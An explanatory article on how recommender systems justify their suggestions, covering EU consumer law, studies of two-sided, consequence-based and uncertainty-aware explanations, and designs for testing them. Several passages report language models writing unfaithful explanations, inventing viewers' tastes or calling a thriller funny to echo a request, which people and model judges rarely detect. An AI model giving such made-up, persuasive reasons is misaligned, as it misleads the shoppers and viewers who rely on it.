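| Explanation for an overstocked blender | Probable position under the directive |
|---|---|
| "It crushes ice" (it doesn't) | Misleading, if it could affect the purchase |
| "We chose this for you because of your past purchases" (the shop chose it to clear stock) | Arguably misleading, since the directive covers deception about a trader's motives |
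| Four true compliments, with no mention that it is very loud | Lawful unless the noise is something that the buyer needs to know |
| "You'll love it" | Lawful exaggeration |

The directive requires explanations to be factual, at least where the facts could influence a purchase. It may also prohibit some unfaithful explanations, but a regulator would have to show that the false reason was likely to change what people bought. It has no general requirement that explanations be balanced, so sellers can usually choose whether to include reasons against an item, as in Tintarev and Masthoff's "You might (not) like this item because…"

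The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November. It would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, keep the rules on misleading actions and omissions, and add new ones for digital services. It is not yet law. According to *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the act enters into force.

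Article 10 of the proposal is the most relevant to explanations. It would prohibit traders from designing or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but only for online platforms. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the new rule would cover every trader with an online interface. Regulators could try to apply it to an assistant that praises sponsored books and neglects the rest, though the wording leaves room to argue about when persuasion becomes manipulation. The Commission could fine traders up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements.

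Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal also explicitly counts continuing to use a service as a decision that consumer law protects. They regard this as a clarification of how authorities already read the directive. Under the proposal, a streaming service that gives a misleading reason to watch one more film could break the rules even if the viewer paid nothing extra.

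The proposal also blacklists ten deceptive designs. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) gives three examples: fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and needlessly complicated ways to refuse. Regulators can recognize these more easily than a one-sided description of a novel. The Commission could add to the list without new legislation, so it could in principle include undisclosed sponsorship in an assistant's advice.

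Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, complains that the proposal still leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies have designed and tested. For features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay, it mainly requires an off switch. The book experiment supports her complaint about sponsored advice, since more than half of the participants chose a promoted book despite a warning and a label on every such book. The proposal also covers AI agents that act on people's behalf, but Sibony and colleagues leave open whether these rules would protect consumers well.

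## Designs that help people choose well

Sellers can usually leave a product's drawbacks out of an explanation without breaking the law, so most will mention them only if they see some benefit. Polleti, de Souza and Cozman (2020) argue in *Why should I not follow you?* that sellers do benefit, because customers gradually come to favour a salesperson who is frank about disadvantages over one who praises everything. Other researchers have tried stating what a choice will lead to, admitting uncertainty, or making people think before they see advice. Most of them asked people what they thought of the explanation or the system, and few measured whether people chose better.

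### Reasons for and against

Polleti and colleagues generate reasons from a knowledge graph, a network of facts that links customers, products and features by relations such as "bought" and "has". Each reason for recommending a product is a path through the network from the customer to that product. In their example, the path goes from the customer to a laptop they bought, then to the laptop's cutting-edge operating system, and then to the Red Phone, which has the same operating system.

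Drawbacks are harder to find because the network records a product's features but not its flaws. The researchers borrow the philosopher Justin Snedegar's idea that a reason against one option can be a reason for a competing option. Their system lists the reasons for the other recommended products, then removes any that also apply to the Red Phone. If the Green Phone has a long-lasting battery and the Red Phone doesn't, that counts against the Red Phone.

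In simulated requests for university courses, this method found a reason against 85% of the recommendations. A stricter rule, which accepted only reasons that favoured every alternative, found none. The looser rule depends on complete data, though. If nobody has entered the Red Phone's battery life, the system will treat the missing fact as a fault.

Polleti and colleagues then tested two-sided explanations on 31 students in a mock phone shop. The students first saw one reason for each recommended phone and chose one. They then saw one reason for and one against each phone, and chose again. Most agreed that the two-sided explanations gave them more confidence in the recommendations and taught them more about the phones. Most also felt more inclined to follow the recommendations, although the researchers had expected that mentioning drawbacks would make the system less persuasive.

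After seeing the drawbacks, 45% of the students changed their choice. The drawbacks probably influenced them, but nobody measured whether the second choice was better, and some students may have switched because being asked again suggested that their first answer was wrong. The ratings are also weak evidence because everyone saw the two-sided explanations second, these contained twice as many reasons, and every question was about whether they were better than the one-sided ones.

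### Why candour can persuade

The students' comments suggest that mentioning a drawback might help to sell a phone by making the recommendation easier to trust. One wrote that balanced recommendations could influence them more "once I feel I am not being misled". Another thought that listing only strong points would create "a certain mistrust about the suggestions".

This reaction is reasonable. Suppose a shopper believes that half the phones on a site would suit them. If the site praises every phone, its praise contains no information, and the shopper should still put the chance at 50%. Now suppose another site states a serious drawback for 80% of unsuitable phones and 10% of suitable ones. When it recommends a phone and admits only that the case attracts fingerprints, the chance that the phone is suitable is

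(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%.

The candid site is more persuasive about this phone because it is more informative, so persuasion and accurate judgement don't always conflict. They still conflict for phones with serious drawbacks, where the chance falls to about 11%. Candour should increase sales for a shop whose products mostly suit the people it recommends them to, and reduce them for one with bad stock to clear.

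However, shoppers have to know that a site is candid, and a seller can imitate candour. Hernandez-Bocanegra, Donkers and Ziegler (2020), in *Effects of Argumentative Explanation Types on the Perception of Review-Based Recommendations*, showed 152 people explanations of hotel recommendations. People preferred explanations with percentages of positive and negative comments to a brief summary in words. But mentioning a drawback helps people choose only if it could change their mind, and for well-rated hotels, both versions played down the complaints, suggesting that they concerned isolated incidents or "very high expectations that were not met". The researchers wrote the explanations by hand for a fixed list of hotels and measured only perceptions, so the preference doesn't show that people judged the hotels well.

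### When people prefer praise

Some people prefer explanations that leave out drawbacks. In *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025) had 129 people rate explanations for popular films. Half of the explanations named three attractions, and the others named two attractions and a mild drawback, such as graphic violence or slow pacing. People trusted the purely positive explanations more (3.31 out of 5 against 2.99), were more satisfied with them, and rated them higher for containing enough information to assess the film (3.44 against 3.18).

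The drawback always came last, after the word "However", and one participant wrote that on reaching it, "instantly I check out". The two-sided explanations also contained one fewer attraction, so this complaint may not explain the whole difference. Ahmad and colleagues asked participants to judge the style and clarity of the explanations, not whether the films would suit them. A warning about violence may help a few viewers avoid a film they would dislike while slightly annoying everyone else, which would lower the explanation's average rating despite that benefit.

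People may want to hear about a camera's faults because cameras are expensive, whereas they can easily stop watching a film. In *Argumentation-Based Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Naveed, Donkers and Ziegler gave 60 students a mock-up with five cameras and asked them to pick the one that best matched a set of requirements. One group read only that other users had given the cameras top ratings. A second read that the cameras matched their preferences and those of similar users. A third read arguments for and against each camera.

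| Average rating out of 5 | Top-rated by users | Matches preferences | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the explanation | 2.87 | 3.75 | 4.35 |
| Enough information | 3.50 | 3.85 | 4.20 |
| Intention to use the system | 2.55 | 3.13 | 3.56 |
| Confidence and trust | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.80 |
| Intention to buy | 3.25 | 3.35 | 3.75 |

The third group's ratings were significantly higher than the first group's in the top three rows, but not for trust or intention to buy. Comparing the third group with the second is a better way to judge the effect of the critical arguments, and the main analysis found no significant difference between those two groups. Even that comparison doesn't isolate the critical arguments, because the third version also added photographers' reviews and advice about styles of photography. Naveed and colleagues measured only opinions, so their study can't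 show which group picked the right camera more often.

### Saying what a choice will lead to

Many buyers don't know what a feature means for them, so Lubos and colleagues tested explanations that state its consequences. Their system stores a prepared sentence for each value of a feature and chooses which to show based on what users have said about themselves. A parent looking at a small apartment might read that "your children will need to share bedrooms", which is easier to picture than a number of rooms.

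The researchers described a recipe's consequences either as helping the user lose weight (a motivating explanation) or as not interfering with weight loss (an avoiding explanation). They compared both with ordinary descriptions of features. The table shows the signed rating gaps, measured against ratings given after a full description.

| | Motivating | Avoiding | Features only |
|---|---|---|---|
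| Apartments | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Recipes | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

The motivating wording seems to have corrected people's underestimate of the recipes, but it produced the largest overestimate of the apartments. Both results would follow if the wording simply made everything sound better, since raising expectations corrects estimates that are too low on average but adds to the error when they are already too high. Each figure comes from about 20 people, so the differences may also be due to chance.

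People decided faster when explanations described consequences rather than features, taking about 132 seconds on average instead of 159, even though the texts about consequences were longer. This suggests that consequences are easier to use, though a quick decision can still be a bad one. Explanations about consequences also go beyond the facts they are based on. A catalogue can list the calories in a dish, but it can't show that one dinner will help anyone lose weight.

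### Showing uncertainty and thin evidence

A service can disclose that its estimates might be wrong. *Missing Pieces* tested this with 51 gig drivers who used a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. Some drivers saw a single figure for the week, and others saw it divided into days. A third version added a pessimistic and an optimistic figure, the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings. A fourth also changed the wording from what "you will earn" to what "a driver following this schedule will earn" on average.

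Ranges increased trust, although the researchers had predicted that they would reduce it by drawing attention to errors. A driver who earns $60 less than the average may be less disappointed if the tool showed that this could happen. The hedged wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they didn't trust it much, which is less welcome because a hedge should make people more careful. The study measured trust and willingness to rely on the tool, so it doesn't establish that ranges or hedges led to better schedules.

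For products, the uncertainty often comes from having few ratings. Suppose one camera averages 4.8 stars from 6 buyers, another averages 4.6 from 600, and the average camera on the site gets 4.0. A common correction adds some imaginary ratings, each equal to the site average, to every camera's total. Adding ten gives the first camera (6 × 4.8 + 10 × 4.0)/16 = 4.3 and the second (600 × 4.6 + 10 × 4.0)/610 ≈ 4.6, so the second now ranks higher. The choice of ten is a judgement about how sceptical to be. If a shop displays "4.8 stars" without the number of ratings, shoppers can't see why they should be sceptical.

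Participants in Tintarev and Masthoff's camera experiment did pay attention to the count, but none of these experiments tested whether it improves people's choices.

The wording should make clear what the confidence refers to. Herlocker's claim of 80% past accuracy was about the system, not the film. "We're 90% sure you'll love it" is also unclear because the buyer can't tell what would count as being wrong. A count of outcomes is clearer, such as "31 of the 40 people who bought this for hiking kept it". It also avoids showing a predicted star rating, which could influence the rating the buyer gives later.

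### Judging before seeing the advice

The best evidence about the quality of people's choices comes from a task with correct answers. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed participants pictures of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something that had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, and identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

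Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and in some cases they also saw a statement of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Others had to think first. Depending on the design, they had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table combines these three designs and shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

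| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Designs that prompt thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The designs that prompt thinking reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it, and accuracy over all meals stayed about the same. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals. For the meals it got right, we can estimate from the overall figures that people picked the right ingredient roughly 72% of the time when they saw the advice immediately and 67% when they had to think first. People who had to think first may have become a little too suspicious of good advice.

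Stating the AI's confidence made no significant difference. The three designs also didn't differ significantly from each other, so there is no evidence here that deciding before seeing the advice works best. In two later experiments, Danry's on headlines and Jones's on advisors that were always wrong, all participants answered before seeing the advice, and many still switched to a wrong answer.

People rated the designs that prompt thinking as more complex (2.95 out of 5 against 2.64). They also trusted the system slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it again, but these differences were not significant. In general, people did better on the meals the AI got wrong when they liked and trusted the system less. When Buçinca and colleagues scored the complete decision, including the replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thought benefited significantly from these designs.

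Shoppers usually have no opinion of an unfamiliar camera, but they could say what matters to them, such as weight or battery life, before the shop recommends anything. This might stop a persuasive text from changing their priorities, but the idea is extrapolated from the meal experiment, which didn't test anything like it. The extra effort is easier to justify when choosing a camera than when choosing a film for tonight.

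### Checking what a language model writes

When a language model writes the explanations, a service can have the text checked before anyone reads it. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Persuasion*, do this with PC-CRS, a system that recommends films in conversation. It works in two steps:

1. The model reads the conversation and the facts about the film, then chooses one of six persuasive strategies that rely on true information. It might cite the film's awards, for instance, or describe how the genre matches what the viewer asked for. It then writes an explanation using that strategy.
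2. A critic, which is also a language model, lists the claims in the explanation and compares them with the facts. It doesn't see the conversation, so the viewer's wishes can't sway it. If it finds an error, the model rewrites the text, up to twice.

The second step addresses a weakness that Qin and colleagues found in an earlier system. The less credible explanations from that system resembled the user's own words more closely and the facts about the film less closely. For example, if a viewer asks for something funny, the system may describe a thriller as funny.

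GPT-4 scored the credibility of the explanations from 1 to 5. PC-CRS averaged 4.15 and 4.20 on two collections of dialogues, compared with 3.87 and 3.85 for the best competing system on each. It also scored highest for persuasiveness, with about 82 on both collections, compared with 77 and 80. Further rounds of rewriting raised credibility but could lower persuasiveness, often because the model simply deleted the false claims.

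The persuasiveness score isn't quite what its name suggests. GPT-4 rated its intention to watch a film from the title (*r*₀), after the explanation (*r*₁) and after reading full details (*r*₂). The score is

1 − (*r*₂ − *r*₁)/(*r*₂ − *r*₀) = (*r*₁ − *r*₀)/(*r*₂ − *r*₀),

multiplied by 100. It measures how far the explanation moved the rating towards the one based on full details. If the three ratings are 2, 4 and 4, the score is 100. If an explanation raises the rating from 3 to 4 but the details lower it to 2, the score is −100. A high score can therefore be a sign of effectiveness, although scores above 100, which come from overselling a good film, can cancel out lower ones in the average.

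ChatGPT simulated the users in this evaluation, so no person watched a film. GPT-4's ratings correlated only moderately with people's (0.59 for intention to watch and 0.62 for credibility). The critic checks only for false claims about the film, so it can miss explanations that are one-sided or unfaithful.

Language models are questionable judges of explanations in other ways too. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from 14 models with those from 216 people. People gave the highest ratings to explanations from a model that was given neither the viewer's history nor the system's reason for choosing the film, and that made up tastes for the viewer. These explanations averaged 3.63 out of 5, against 3.12 for short explanations that gave the real connection. The 14 models also rated the explanations with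 made-up tastes higher, at 3.55 against 2.61.

The invented explanations were also longer, and both people and models tended to prefer longer texts, so they may have liked the detail more than the invention. Still, neither people nor models reliably noticed that the reasons were false. Wardatzky and colleagues suggest using models to narrow down a large set of drafts, having people evaluate the ones that remain, and checking the facts separately.

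### Redesigning a camera recommendation

Suppose a shopper has said that they want a camera for hiking trips, and the shop recommends one with this line:

> Perfect for you! This top-rated camera takes stunning photos, and you'll love it.

The line would suit any camera in the shop. A better explanation might read:

> The Veldt compact camera costs $480. It weighs 300 g and fits in a jacket pocket. The battery lasts for about 250 photos, so you would need a spare for a long weekend without power. The 10× zoom will help you photograph distant animals. Only 6 of the 38 buyers who rated this camera mention hiking. We suggested it because people who looked at the same cameras as you often bought it. Nobody paid us to show it.

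The evidence for these changes is uneven.

| Change | Closest evidence | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Give the type, brand and price | Tintarev and Masthoff's camera experiment | Accuracy of judgement, checked against reviews |
| Say what the weight and battery life mean on a hike | Lubos and colleagues | Accuracy of judgement, with unclear results |
| Include a drawback | Polleti and colleagues; Naveed and colleagues | Trust and preference |
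| Put the drawback before the last attraction | Comments from participants in the study by Ahmad and colleagues | No test of the order |
| Say how many buyers have rated it | *Missing Pieces* | Trust and willingness to rely, with ranges of earnings |
| Give the true reason for the choice | Wardatzky and colleagues | Preference, which favoured invented reasons |
| Check each fact against the catalogue | Qin and colleagues | Credibility of the text, mostly judged by a language model |

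Only the first change has reasonable evidence that it improves judgement. The explanation keeps those basic facts for every customer because Tintarev and Masthoff's participants judged cameras less accurately when they saw only the features they had chosen. None of these studies tested the two kinds of feature together.

No direct evidence shows that the number of ratings, the true reason for the recommendation or the position of the drawback helps people choose well. Giving the true reason may even make the explanation less popular. It is still worth including, because a shopper who viewed those cameras for someone else can then see that the recommendation rests on a mistake. The shop must take the stated reason from its records.

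Users might prefer a small chart to the sentence about ratings. Ain, Chatti and colleagues (*Visual or Textual*, 2026) showed 54 users of an educational recommender the same information as graphics and as text, and the graphics increased trust and satisfaction. The study didn't test whether users chose better material.

### A test that a platform could run

The shop can find out whether the new explanation works by running an experiment over about six months:

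1. Randomly assign each customer to the sales line or the new explanation, and keep them in that group throughout. Both groups get the same recommendations in the same order.
2. Ask a random tenth of customers, before they buy, how much they expect to like the camera. Asking everyone might change how people shop.
3. Record returns. Three months after delivery, ask every buyer to rate the camera, without showing the explanation again.
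4. Ask a sample of customers how much they trust the recommendations in the first week, then once a month. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports that trust in a music recommender depended on its accuracy, formed quickly and then persisted, so a survey only at the end could miss the important period.
5. In the last month, show both groups the same plain text, and count how many customers in each return to the shop and accept another recommendation.

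The main result should be the number of satisfied owners among all customers in a group, including those who bought nothing. The figures below are invented. The last row shows an explanation so discouraging that hardly anyone buys.

| Per 1,000 customers | Bought a camera | Returned it | Kept it and later gave it 4 or 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales line | 50 | 10 | 24 |
| New explanation | 42 | 4 | 30 |
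| Discouraging explanation | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A shop that counted sales would choose the sales line. One that looked only at the percentage of buyers who were satisfied would choose the discouraging explanation, because all of its buyers were. One that counted satisfied owners per 1,000 customers would choose the new explanation. This count should include any camera bought from the shop, because a good explanation may lead a customer to buy a different model.

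The shop would need about 11,400 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 24 and 30 per 1,000, and more if some buyers don't answer the survey. Disappointed buyers may be more or less likely to answer than other buyers, so the shop should offer everyone the same small reward and compare response rates between the groups.

With enough customers, the shop could show a third group the new explanation without the sentence about the drawback. If that version sold more cameras but left fewer owners satisfied, the shop would know how much the sentence had helped its customers. A film service could run a similar test by recording which films people stop watching partway through and asking for a rating the next day.
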